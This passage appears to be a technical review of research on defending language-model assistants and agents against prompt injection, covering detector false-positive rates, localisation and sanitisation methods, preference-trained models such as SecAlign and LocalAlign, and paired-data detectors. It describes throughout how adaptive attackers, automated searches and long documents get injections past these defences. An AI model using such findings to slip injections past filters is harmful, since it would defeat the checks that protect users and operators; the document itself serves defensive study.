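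Changing the threshold would not have solved the false positive problem in the detectors that Shire and Kim trained. They tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above. DeBERTa's lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%, and no encoder got down to 10% in any training run. In one run, about a third of all the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks. Rescaling the scores to better estimate probability did not help, because it left the order of the prompts unchanged.

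When the subject changed, DistilBERT failed in two opposite ways that an average over subjects would have hidden. It caught only 44% of attacks phrased in programming terms, although it had caught nearly all attacks in the ordinary test. In legal text it caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless passages, with large differences between training runs.

Changing the format of prompts mostly caused false alarms. Shire and Kim formatted prompts to look like tool output, embedded them in surrounding text or added an official-looking prefix. With the prefix, DeBERTa flagged 92% of harmless prompts. These prompts came from the security set, so many would have been flagged even without the prefix, but pre-filters for agents routinely have to read tool output and long passages.

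### The experiment with 419 hard negatives

The standard remedy for over-defence is to train on hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim retrained both encoders with 419 added hard negatives, which followed the style of their specially written prompts but did not overlap with the test.

| Share of harmless prompts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
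|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 specially written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| 872 public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Training with 419 hard negatives appeared to solve over-defence on the team's own prompts, but DeBERTa hardly changed on the public prompts, and DistilBERT's improvement there was too inconsistent across the five training runs to be statistically reliable. Training with 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead made no consistent difference to the public prompts. F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same, so it would not have revealed the gap between the two sets of prompts. F1 on specialist subjects fell by one to three points.

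What the encoders learned did not carry over to other people's prompts, so they seem to have learned what the new examples looked like rather than the difference between describing an attack and attempting one. Shire and Kim offer this reliance on surface features as a hypothesis, because they did not examine the encoders' internal workings. The word-frequency model is easier to inspect. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "tool" pushed its score towards an attack, and terms associated with overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the harmless public prompts. It assigned a 0.85 probability of injection to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking.

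Phrasing also affected how often DeBERTa flagged the public prompts. It flagged 59% of those that gave the model a role, a fictional scenario or a command to run, compared with 25% of the rest. People often phrase legitimate requests this way. The source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect. Before the retraining, DeBERTa flagged 37% of prompts from the one collection that had contributed nothing to its training, and 18% and 5% from the two that had contributed paraphrases of other prompts. Hard negatives drawn from realistic sources might therefore work better than specially written ones, but Shire and Kim did not try them or train on pairs of texts that differ only in the injection.

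The experiment also makes PIGuard's score on NotInject harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the 1,000 corrective training texts and the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt template. The test sentences therefore resemble the training texts, much as Shire and Kim's own prompts resembled their hard negatives. PIGuard's accuracy on harmless text from two other benchmarks also rose, from 81% to 86%. This gain is much smaller than the one on NotInject, but it is a better guide to PIGuard's likely benefit for ordinary users.

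### Unfamiliar attacks

Recall depends just as heavily on the test set. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's jailbreak test, 37% in PIDS-Bench, and 2% in *WebAgentGuard* (2026), which tested detectors on web pages with deceptive pop-ups. Part of the spread comes from differences in set-up. Meta chose a threshold for its own test, while Shire and Kim used the default. They did not try others because, they said, the model gives only a label, but Meta's documentation shows it producing scores. Prompt Guard 2 is also not meant to flag pop-ups that mislead an agent without explicitly trying to override its instructions. Even so, an operator who relied on the model card's 97.5% figure when installing the filter in a web agent would greatly overestimate how many attacks it catches.

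*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tests defences against three tiers of attack in its benchmark, PromptSleuth-Bench. The easy tier repeats techniques from earlier benchmarks. The medium tier adds new ones, including emotional pressure and instructions split across several places. The hard tier mixes injected tasks with legitimate ones in the same input. Most of the defences tested are larger and slower than a typical pre-filter. DataSentinel, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, and PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model to find them.

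| Tier | DataSentinel FPR | DataSentinel missed | PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Medium | 40% | 55% | 12% |
| Hard | 100% | 28% | 35% |

DataSentinel went from a perfect score to flagging every harmless input in the hard tier, so its lower miss rate there doesn't show better detection. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size, because the paper also reports an overall miss rate of 67% for DataSentinel on the same benchmark, which no weighting of its miss rates in the three tiers could produce.

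Wang, Zhang and Gu's own detector is designed to rely as little as possible on wording. It uses a language model to summarise each task in the input in a few words, then checks whether every task fits the application's purpose. With GPT-5-mini, its false-positive and false-negative rates were both below 0.1% on their benchmark, PromptSleuth-Bench. On AgentDojo, which they did not design, it missed 3.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, false alarms on PromptSleuth-Bench rose to 14%, mostly because the model mistook task-like passages in ordinary data for injected tasks. Comparing tasks seems to generalise better than matching phrases, but each check took 1.8 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and nearly 14 with GPT-5-mini, so the detector suits the second stage of a cascade better than the first.

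A detector may fail on a new attack because it has not learned to detect the technique, or because it relied on particular words or on where instructions usually appear in the text. Few studies separate these causes. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) notes that no earlier study had controlled for both vocabulary and position while also excluding whole attack types from training.

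### Real traffic and real attackers

How many users DeBERTa would wrongly block depends on how often they write about security, system prompts and similar topics, because its false-positive rate in PIDS-Bench was 1.2% on ordinary prompts and 31% on public security prompts. If such prompts made up 1% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.5%. At a software company's help desk where they made up 30%, it would be about 10%. The 1% and 30% shares are invented, because Shire and Kim had no deployment traffic with verified labels to estimate them from.

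Benchmarks also contain far more attacks than most applications receive, and precision falls as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculated the effect for DeBERTa, with the threshold tuned on validation data. They found that 89% of its alerts would be real with nine harmless prompts for each attack, but only 7% with 999. The calculation uses the low FPR from the ordinary test, so the share of real alerts would be smaller in an application with many security questions.

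The set of attacks in each collection is also fixed, and Meta warns that people may design new attacks specifically to get past Prompt Guard. In a small trial by Munirathinam, one detector went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to catching none once the attacker knew how it compared words.

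## Experiments on splitting the input before checking it

Most of these benchmarks consist of short prompts, but assistants also have to process reports, code changes and long email threads. A conference paper can exceed 10,000 tokens, about twenty times what Prompt Guard 2 can process at once, so developers may have to split it. Splitting also counters dilution, where a short injection has little effect on the score of a long text, and it lets the application delete one piece and keep the rest.

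Splitting the input also raises the risk of false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measured how this risk grows with the length of the text. Its detector, DeFuse, looks for injections that stay dormant until a later event. It slides a 15-word window along the text, five words at a time, and gives the text the score of its most suspicious window. At the threshold that caught every attack, it flagged 0.2% of harmless 20-word texts and 29.6% of harmless 2,000-word texts.

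A 20-word text contains two such windows and a 2,000-word text contains 398. If every window had the same small chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate for the longer texts would be about 33%, close to the measured figure. The measured rate rose with length overall but dipped at 500 words. DeFuse's AUROC stayed above 0.997 at every length, so it did not reflect the increase in false alarms. Szczepaniak and colleagues advise operators to set different thresholds for different text lengths.

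### Fixed lengths and changes of meaning

A fixed-length splitter needs a window size W and a stride S, the distance between the starts of neighbouring pieces. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), which is about document search rather than security, defines piece i as the tokens from position (i − 1)S to (i − 1)S + W. If W and S are both 500, a text of 1,200 tokens becomes three pieces, and the first boundary splits an injection that spans tokens 490 to 510. A stride of 250 adds a piece from 250 to 750 that contains the whole injection, but roughly doubles the number of checks.

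Splitting by meaning puts the boundaries where the topic changes, or lets a language model choose them. The pieces vary in length, and some systems cut the longest ones again to fit a limit. In document search, a good piece answers a query, but a security filter needs boundaries exactly where the attacker's text begins and ends, so that deleting the piece removes only the attack. Some inputs come with usable boundaries, such as those between messages in an email thread or between reviews of a product.

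### PromptLocate's three steps

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, designed a method to find the injection within a text that a detector has already flagged.

In its first step, PromptLocate splits the text into sentences, then splits each sentence between any neighbouring words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity below a threshold. A word's embedding is a list of numbers that a language model has learned for it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Jia and colleagues tried five thresholds on 556 contaminated texts and chose 0. The resulting pieces averaged 11 words in one test, compared with 18 for whole sentences.

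In the second step, PromptLocate looks for pieces that carry instructions. It uses a modified version of DataSentinel, which prompts a language model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the code is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. DataSentinel was built to check whole texts, so Jia and colleagues gave it extra training on pieces. Even so, a single piece may contain too little of an instruction to trigger the detector, so PromptLocate checks pieces in groups and looks for the earliest piece that, together with everything before it, triggers the detector.

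PromptLocate uses a binary search to find injected pieces quickly. Suppose there are eight pieces and the sixth completes a hostile instruction. The detector passes pieces 1 to 4, flags pieces 1 to 6 and passes pieces 1 to 5, so three checks identify piece 6. PromptLocate sets that piece aside and repeats the search until the detector passes what remains. This method works only if a flagged group stays flagged when more text is added. In a long document, the added text could dilute the instruction enough for the detector to miss it.

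The third step deals with injected data. An injection may contain an instruction and some material for the model to work on, such as a request to translate a sentence followed by the sentence. The sentence contains no instruction, so the detector tends to miss it. PromptLocate examines the text between two flagged pieces, or after the last one, and tests whether its opening part fits with what follows:

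inconsistency = log P(later text | user's task, earlier text) − log P(later text | user's task, earlier text, suspect text)

P is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2, assigns to the later text. A positive score means the suspect text made the later text less likely, so the suspect text probably doesn't belong. PromptLocate removes the stretch's shortest opening part that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the detector passes. If no part qualifies, it removes the whole stretch, which can extend to the end of the document.

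### PromptLocate's accuracy on short texts

Jia and colleagues tested the method on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation. Each task served as both the user's request and the attacker's, giving 49 combinations and 4,900 contaminated texts for each of seven attacks. They also used 949 contaminated tool results from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model.

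Jia and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the text that PromptLocate identified with the actual injection, using a word-overlap score that equals 1 for a perfect match. On OpenPromptInjection, the average was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every attack, while methods that trace a model's answer back to the words that influenced it scored between 0.21 and 0.78. They also scored how well the main model carried out the attacker's task. Removing the identified text lowered that score from 0.28–0.50 to 0.06–0.08. Part of the remainder is coincidence, because a model that gets the user's task wrong sometimes gives the attacker's answer by chance. On AgentDojo, overlap ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and attack success fell from 23–92% to at most 6%.

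The choice of boundaries mattered mainly when the injection was at a random position instead of at the end. For random positions, overlap was 0.92 with PromptLocate's boundaries, 0.83 with whole sentences and 0.81 with single words. For injections at the end, it was 0.97 with PromptLocate's boundaries and 0.96 with whole sentences.

The group search made a larger difference in a test on product reviews, where each review was one piece. For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues mixed seven genuine reviews with three that together carried one injection. When the modified detector checked the reviews one at a time, it wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones and missed 32% of those carrying the injection. With the group search and the consistency test, the rates fell to 1% and 2%. Even when the input is split in the right places, checking each piece on its own is evidently not enough.

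Jia and colleagues then ran eight adaptive tests, in which the attacker knew how PromptLocate worked. Four targeted the first step, two the second and two the third. Overlap stayed between 0.86 and 0.96, and the score for the attacker's task was at most 0.09 after removal. These tests assume that a detector has already flagged the text; if an attacker evades the detector, PromptLocate never runs. Some of the attacks were also weak, scoring only 0.14 before any removal. The method is unlikely to work against false information that contains no instruction, such as an invented complaint in a review that the assistant is rating.

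The cleaned texts were still useful. On OpenPromptInjection, the main model kept at least 85% of its normal performance on each of the user's tasks, with no loss on summarization. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks it kept about 80%. However, these figures cover only contaminated texts, not harmless documents that a detector flagged by mistake and PromptLocate then cut. The texts were also short by the standards of office work. Jia and colleagues' timing examples have 76 and 356 words and took 10 and 22 seconds.

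### LongPIBench

Four of PromptLocate's five authors later tested it on much longer documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark with four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents for each task, and the benchmark also includes real documents, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the Enron archive. The documents range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

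They first ran nine detectors on whole documents. Four of them were useless because they gave the same answer every time. ProtectAI's classifier and a detector based on embeddings passed every synthetic document, hostile or not, while a DistilBERT classifier and the original form of the secret-code test flagged every one. The ranges for the other five cover the four tasks:

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
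|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every attack, but it would have blocked 95 of the 100 harmless email threads. It flagged all of the real Enron threads. PIShield, which reads a language model's internal activity, raised no false alarms but missed 85% of the attacks in synthetic email threads.

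Liu and colleagues then cut the documents into pieces of equal length, ran the detectors on each piece and flagged a document if any of its pieces was flagged. Smaller pieces reduced the misses but greatly increased the false alarms, as the formula for many pieces predicts. Larger pieces had the reverse effect. No size gave any detector a good balance. The experiment covers only fixed-length pieces and the simplest rule for combining their results, so better boundaries or a group search might still help.

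PromptLocate uses both. Liu and colleagues tested it in a complete system in which DataSentinel flags the document, PromptLocate finds the injection and the application removes it. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned model. The percentages are attack success rates on the synthetic documents.

| Task | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
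| Paper review | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Email summary | 97% | 45% | 40% |
| Code review | 94% | 47% | 71% |

On three benchmarks with short texts, neither defence had let more than 1% of attacks succeed. With 100 documents per task, each figure in the table could be off by up to about ten percentage points, far too little to explain the change. Missed detections can't explain most of PromptLocate's failures, because DataSentinel caught every attack on three of the tasks and 86% on the fourth. In most of the successful attacks, PromptLocate must have removed the wrong text or too little of the injection.

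Results on real documents were similar overall, but some varied widely. Attacks against PromptLocate succeeded 87% of the time on real papers and between 23% and 31% of the time on the other three tasks. On real CVs, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with no defence and 100% of the time against Meta SecAlign 8B, though Liu and colleagues warn that the 70-billion-parameter version may do better. Against GPT-5.6, a newer general-purpose model, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no added defence, averaged over the four tasks.

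Length is probably only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues say they used the same attack on the short benchmarks and their own, but the averages they give for their own match the results in the table, which came from a stronger attack. In a more controlled test, they kept the attack fixed and varied how much of each paper the model saw. With the abstract alone, 13% of attacks succeeded against PromptLocate and none against Meta SecAlign 8B. Adding two sections raised these rates only to 19% and 2%, well below the 56% and 100% for paper review in the main test.

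The attack success rate against SecInfer, a defence that compares several reasoning paths, had also been close to zero on the short benchmarks, but 92% of attacks succeeded when the model saw only the abstract. For SecInfer, at least, the attack or the task must matter more than length. Liu and colleagues suggest that added text might weaken the other defences by diluting the signal of an injection or by changing the relative positions of trusted and hostile instructions, but they did not separate the two effects.

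### Removing text without classifying pieces

Two other defences remove suspect text without splitting the input and judging each piece. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that an injection only works if a model follows it. It gives the document to a small helper model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to follow any instructions it finds there. The helper produces a single token, and PISanitizer reads the helper's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the document influenced that token. It smooths the weights, groups peaks that lie close together and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, in case there are several injections. An injection that is more effective at making a model follow it should also receive more attention, which makes it easier to find.

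DataFilter rewrites the document instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned the same Llama model to copy a text while leaving out any injection. They used about 19,000 ordinary instructions with accompanying data, each in one clean version and three with simulated attacks. Early versions of the filter sometimes invented an ending after removing something from a text, or repeated the text endlessly. The researchers addressed these faults by training on texts that stop abruptly and adding a special end-of-output marker. Tool results often come as structured data, which a rewrite can corrupt, so DataFilter takes them apart, filters each name and value separately and puts them back together.

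Geng and colleagues compared both defences with PromptLocate on six long-input tasks from LongBench, with 4,000 to 20,000 tokens each. The table shows scores on harmless inputs for four of these tasks, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the range of attack success across all six tasks under one fixed attack, and the average time per harmless request, including the main model's reply.

| Defence | Questions about a paper | Questions across documents | Code completion | Finding a passage | Attacks succeeding | Time |
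|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 27–97% | 10 s |
| PromptLocate | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0–5% | 761 s |
| DataFilter | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0–30% | 16 s |
| PISanitizer | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0–1% | 10 s |

PromptLocate stopped nearly all attacks here, unlike in LongPIBench, but it also caused many ordinary tasks to fail. DataSentinel had wrongly flagged every harmless input, so PromptLocate searched for injections that did not exist and deleted legitimate text. Its rule of removing a whole stretch of text when the consistency test finds no stopping point may have made this worse. Heavy deletion can also remove an injection by chance, which might partly explain the low attack success, although the two studies also used different tasks and attacks.

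PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from harmless inputs. Under attack, about 80% of the tokens it removed belonged to the injection, and it removed about 90% of the injection's tokens. Its errors affected code completion most, where the score fell from 0.42 normally to 0.37 under attack. These results come from PISanitizer's own designers, and the comparison put DataFilter at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues had designed it for shorter inputs. On AgentDojo, where tool results are shorter, DataFilter lowered the share of tasks completed only from 81.4% to 79.4% when there was no attack, and at most 1.2% of fixed attacks succeeded.

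PISanitizer did worse on that benchmark. It reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 82% to 71%, although it cut attack success from 48% to 3%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 affected tasks and found that 11 depended on a legitimate instruction in the data, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. PISanitizer finds instructions but can't distinguish a supplier's request from an attacker's. A thread about an office move would be full of such requests, and a summary without them would be of little use.

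DataFilter also receives the user's request, so it can keep instructions that are relevant to that request. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the request, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but only because the filter deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. The full version works less well when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to extract the actual request first.

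Both teams also tried adaptive attacks. Geng and colleagues ran six against PISanitizer, two of which used automated optimisation, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. DataFilter stopped nearly all the adaptive attacks that people wrote by hand. But a much stronger attacker, a language model that knew the defence and kept revising its attacks, succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 100% without a defence. Some of the successful injections imitated a necessary step in the user's task, exploiting the same request that helps DataFilter keep legitimate instructions.

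## Experiments on adapters trained with contrasting examples

DataFilter and PISanitizer clean a text before the main model reads it. The last layer of the cascade is the contrastive adapter, a term for several designs that differ in what they change and in what their training compares.

### Pairs of answers and pairs of inputs

SecAlign, its successor Meta SecAlign and the newer LocalAlign change how the main model answers. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) sets out the training objective that all three build on. Other systems detect injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small separate model trained on twin web pages, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes trained probes that read a model's internal activity.

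Two further designs keep the main model's weights frozen. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter to write a warning, which the main model then reads. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) uses adapters that act only on text the application has marked as untrusted.

| System | What developers train | What each pair contains | Does the loss compare the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Meta SecAlign, LocalAlign | The main model | Two answers to the same injected input | Yes |
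| BrowseSafe-Guard | A separate detector | A page with and without an injection | Yes |
| Matched-negatives probes | A classifier of internal activity | A point in an agent's work with and without an injection | No |
| RedVisor | An adapter that checks the input | A text with and without an injection | No |
| Semantic Overlays | Adapters for marked text | An injected text and the answer to its clean version | No |

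In the strict sense, a contrastive loss acts on internal representations, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode its inputs. It pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar examples apart. None of the systems in the table uses such a loss. SecAlign and its successors compare the probabilities of two answers, and BrowseSafe-Guard compares the scores of two pages, so they are contrastive only in a looser sense. The remaining three use paired data with an ordinary loss that treats each example separately. Their results are therefore evidence about training on pairs, but provide little evidence about whether pushing representations apart would work better.

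### SecAlign's preference objective

Each SecAlign training example consists of an input that contains an injection and two answers, one to the user's task and one to the injected instruction. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the user asks whether a statement about a weather forecast is true or false, and the correct answer is "True". An instruction inside the forecast asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98, and the model learns to prefer "True" to "98".

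The training method is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log [π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)] )

- x is the whole input: the user's request and the text with the injection.
- c is the correct answer, and t is the answer the attacker wants.
- π(c | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer c.
- π₀(c | x) is the probability that a frozen reference copy of the model assigns to it.
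- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference copy gives "True" a probability of 0.2 and "98" a probability of 0.6. Before training, the two models give the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises "True" to 0.4 and lowers "98" to 0.06, the loss with β at 0.1 falls to 0.55. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it would also fall if both answers became less likely, as long as the injected answer's probability fell by a larger proportion.

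An earlier method, StruQ, trained the model on injected inputs, but only to produce the correct answer. It also introduced reserved markers that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and a front end that keeps outsiders from typing them. SecAlign kept the training on injected inputs and added the penalty on the wrong answer.

Meta SecAlign changed the training data in two ways. It placed injections at random positions, so that the model couldn't just learn to ignore instructions in one part of the input. It also took the training answers from the model itself instead of outside annotators, which changes the model's normal behaviour less. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions that resembles the training data, Gong and colleagues found that hand-written attacks succeeded 89% of the time against undefended Llama 3.1 8B, 9% against StruQ and 1.4% against Meta SecAlign.

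### LocalAlign's harder training pairs

The answers "True" and "98" are easy to tell apart because only one is the right kind of answer. Gong and colleagues argue that a model trained on such pairs learns too loose a boundary around the correct answer. A real attacker might want a shopping assistant to recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1, and both look like proper answers to the user's question.

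They first tested whether wrong answers closer to the correct one are more likely to get past the defence. Across 6,133 examples, a SecAlign-trained model gave closer wrong answers a higher probability, but the correlation was weak (−0.22).

LocalAlign generates closer pairs automatically. It starts from a model with SecAlign-style training and uses a language model to write a new instruction for the same broad kind of task, one that works on the same data but needs a meaningfully different answer. For the forecast, the new instruction might ask whether rain is likely, with the answer "False". The model being trained then has to prefer "True" to "False", which it can do only by distinguishing who asked which question.

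The method also gives more weight to difficult pairs. For each pair it computes a margin, log π(c | x) − log π(t | x), and raises β when the margin is below the average for the current batch. With the published settings, β ranges from 0.037 to 0.27 instead of staying at 0.1. The method trains a rank-64 LoRA adapter on two of the matrices in the model's attention layers.

Gong and colleagues estimate that the alternative, searching for the most effective wording of each injection during training, would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning.

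The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama 3.1 8B on test sets that differ from the training data. The first figure in each cell is for the most successful of several hand-written attack types. The second is for attackers who use the model's weights to imitate its reserved markers.

| Test set | No defence | Meta SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 74% / 78% | 44% / 55% | 8% / 23% |
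| Qasper (questions about papers) | 83% / 87% | 45% / 56% | 7% / 9% |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 81% / 74% | 13.5% / 6.4% | 0% / 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90% / 92% | 8% / 24% | 0% / 0.2% |

Meta SecAlign's low ASR on AlpacaFarm did not carry over to questions about documents, which fits its poor results on the long documents of LongPIBench. LocalAlign did much better, although HotpotQA remained difficult. On a second base model, Qwen3 4B, LocalAlign's highest ASR was 15.7%, on InjecAgent, where Meta SecAlign's was 68.2%.

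The closer pairs account for only part of the improvement. When Gong and colleagues kept the rest of their method but used the older kind of pair, the ASR for hand-written attacks was 24% on HotpotQA and 27% on Qasper, still well below Meta SecAlign's. On InjecAgent it was 21.5%, higher than Meta SecAlign's, so the closer pairs accounted for all of the improvement there. Removing the extra weight on difficult pairs raised the ASR to 20% on both HotpotQA and Qasper.

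Two of the adaptive tests used stronger attackers. The first used GCG, an automated search that uses a model's weights to find a string of tokens that produces a chosen answer. A version adapted to the defences succeeded on 92% of AlpacaFarm items with no defence, 2.4% with Meta SecAlign and 0.5% with LocalAlign. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 208 items, so the last two would be five successes and one, too few to rank the defences. In the second test, a language model learned from the defended model's responses how to write injections, without access to its weights. Averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper, it succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 65% with Meta SecAlign and 25.5% with LocalAlign, which is still a high failure rate for an assistant that reads strangers' documents.

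Gong and colleagues describe LocalAlign's effect on ordinary performance as small, with scores at most two percentage points below Meta SecAlign's on five benchmarks. The loss relative to the undefended models is larger. Qwen3's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge and reasoning test, fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Llama's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. Meta SecAlign had already caused most of both drops.

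Neither method protects much against false information. When attackers planted false facts in the documents instead of instructions, the attack success rate was 60% with no defence, 58% with Meta SecAlign and 53% with LocalAlign. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a document, but it still has to rely on the document's facts to answer questions about it.

### BrowseSafe++ and its twin web pages

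In Shire and Kim's experiment, training on harmless lookalikes removed false alarms only for prompts in the same style. Training on pairs can help a detector in a different way. If every attacked text is paired with a copy that is identical except for the injection, the detector cannot use topic, layout or source to tell the two groups apart.

BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 such pairs of web pages. Most come from pages that a browser agent, a model that reads and uses websites for people, visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models each judged every candidate page twice, and Chen and colleagues kept a page if at least four of the six judgements were that it contained an injection. To protect privacy, a language model replaced real names and rewrote the longer passages outside the injection. The attacked version is the rewritten page with the original injection in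 it, and the twin is the same page without the injection.

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard. It consists of two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. The loss for a pair is:

loss = ½ [BCE(f(a), 1) + BCE(f(b), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(a) + f(b))

Here a is the attacked page, b is its twin and f is the detector's raw score. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual classification loss and is high when the score points to the wrong label. The last term compares the two pages' scores. Softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and grows steadily when z is positive, so the term shrinks as the attacked page's score rises further above its twin's. For the text detector, the target gap m is 0.5 and the comparison's weight λ is 0.75. A feature that raises both scores equally, such as the page's topic,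 doesn't change the comparison.

In use, the detector processes only one page at a time. It splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest window score. The following figures are for pages in Markdown, a simple text format. The recall figures are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
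|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 84% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard did even better on raw HTML, catching 98% of attacks and flagging 1.4% of clean pages. It costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large general-purpose models. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage, because those models were given a written policy and no training on the benchmark.

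The detector could also have learned to notice passages whose style differs from their surroundings, because the language model rewrote the longer passages on each page but left the injection as it was. Doing so would have improved its results on the test pages. Pairing removes differences between the original pages, but not differences introduced in making the pairs. Chen and colleagues also don't report results for a detector trained without the comparison term, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy comes from that term and how much from having many realistic examples.

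In a test of the text detector against an adaptive attacker, a system of language models revised each injection after seeing how an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite responded, with up to 64 attempts for each of 1,024 tasks. The unrevised injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks without the detector and 1.4% with it. After eight attempts the rates were 79% and 60%, and after 64 they were 94% and 84%. Of the 862 successes against the protected agent, 848 came from pages that the detector had passed. The detector also blocked some clean pages, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

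### The matched-negatives probe study

Kale and Vishwanath examined probes that read an agent's internal activity each time it is about to act. These probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. A probe is usually the first stage in a series of checks, where later stages confirm its alarms, so a false alarm triggers another check and does not necessarily block anything.

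The standard way to train such a probe uses only runs with an attack. The positive examples are the points where the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are the other points in the same runs. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool result longer, so position and length reveal which examples are positive. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool result, with no access to the text or the model. In the standard test it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, almost as good as the probes.

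They then added two kinds of matched negatives to the training data. A clean twin is the same point in a run of the same task without an attack. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. They also added the attacker's requests without special formatting as positive examples. This prevents the probe from treating the formatting as proof of an attack.

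The table gives medians over six open-weight models at the default threshold. "Familiar" applications were in the training data, though with different tasks from those in the test, and "new" applications were not. Kale and Vishwanath also changed the classifier, so the middle row separates the effect of that change from that of the new data.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged (familiar / new) | Look-alikes flagged (familiar / new) | Plain injections caught (familiar / new) |
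|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% / 70% | 98% / 94% | 98% / 95% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% / 39% | 95% / 81% | 97% / 89% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 96% / 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms on clean twins fell from 80% to 17% with almost no loss of detection. The new classifier accounts for 21 percentage points of that drop and the matched negatives for the other 42. Each kind of negative removed a different error. Training with only clean twins as negatives left 89% of look-alikes flagged, while training with only look-alikes left 37% of clean twins flagged.

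In unfamiliar applications, the new probe caught only 58% of plain injections, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Much of this gap comes from the threshold, because the new probe scores everything lower in these applications. It still ranks plain injections above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe does, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. For four of the six models, most of the attacks it missed were ones the agent had ignored.

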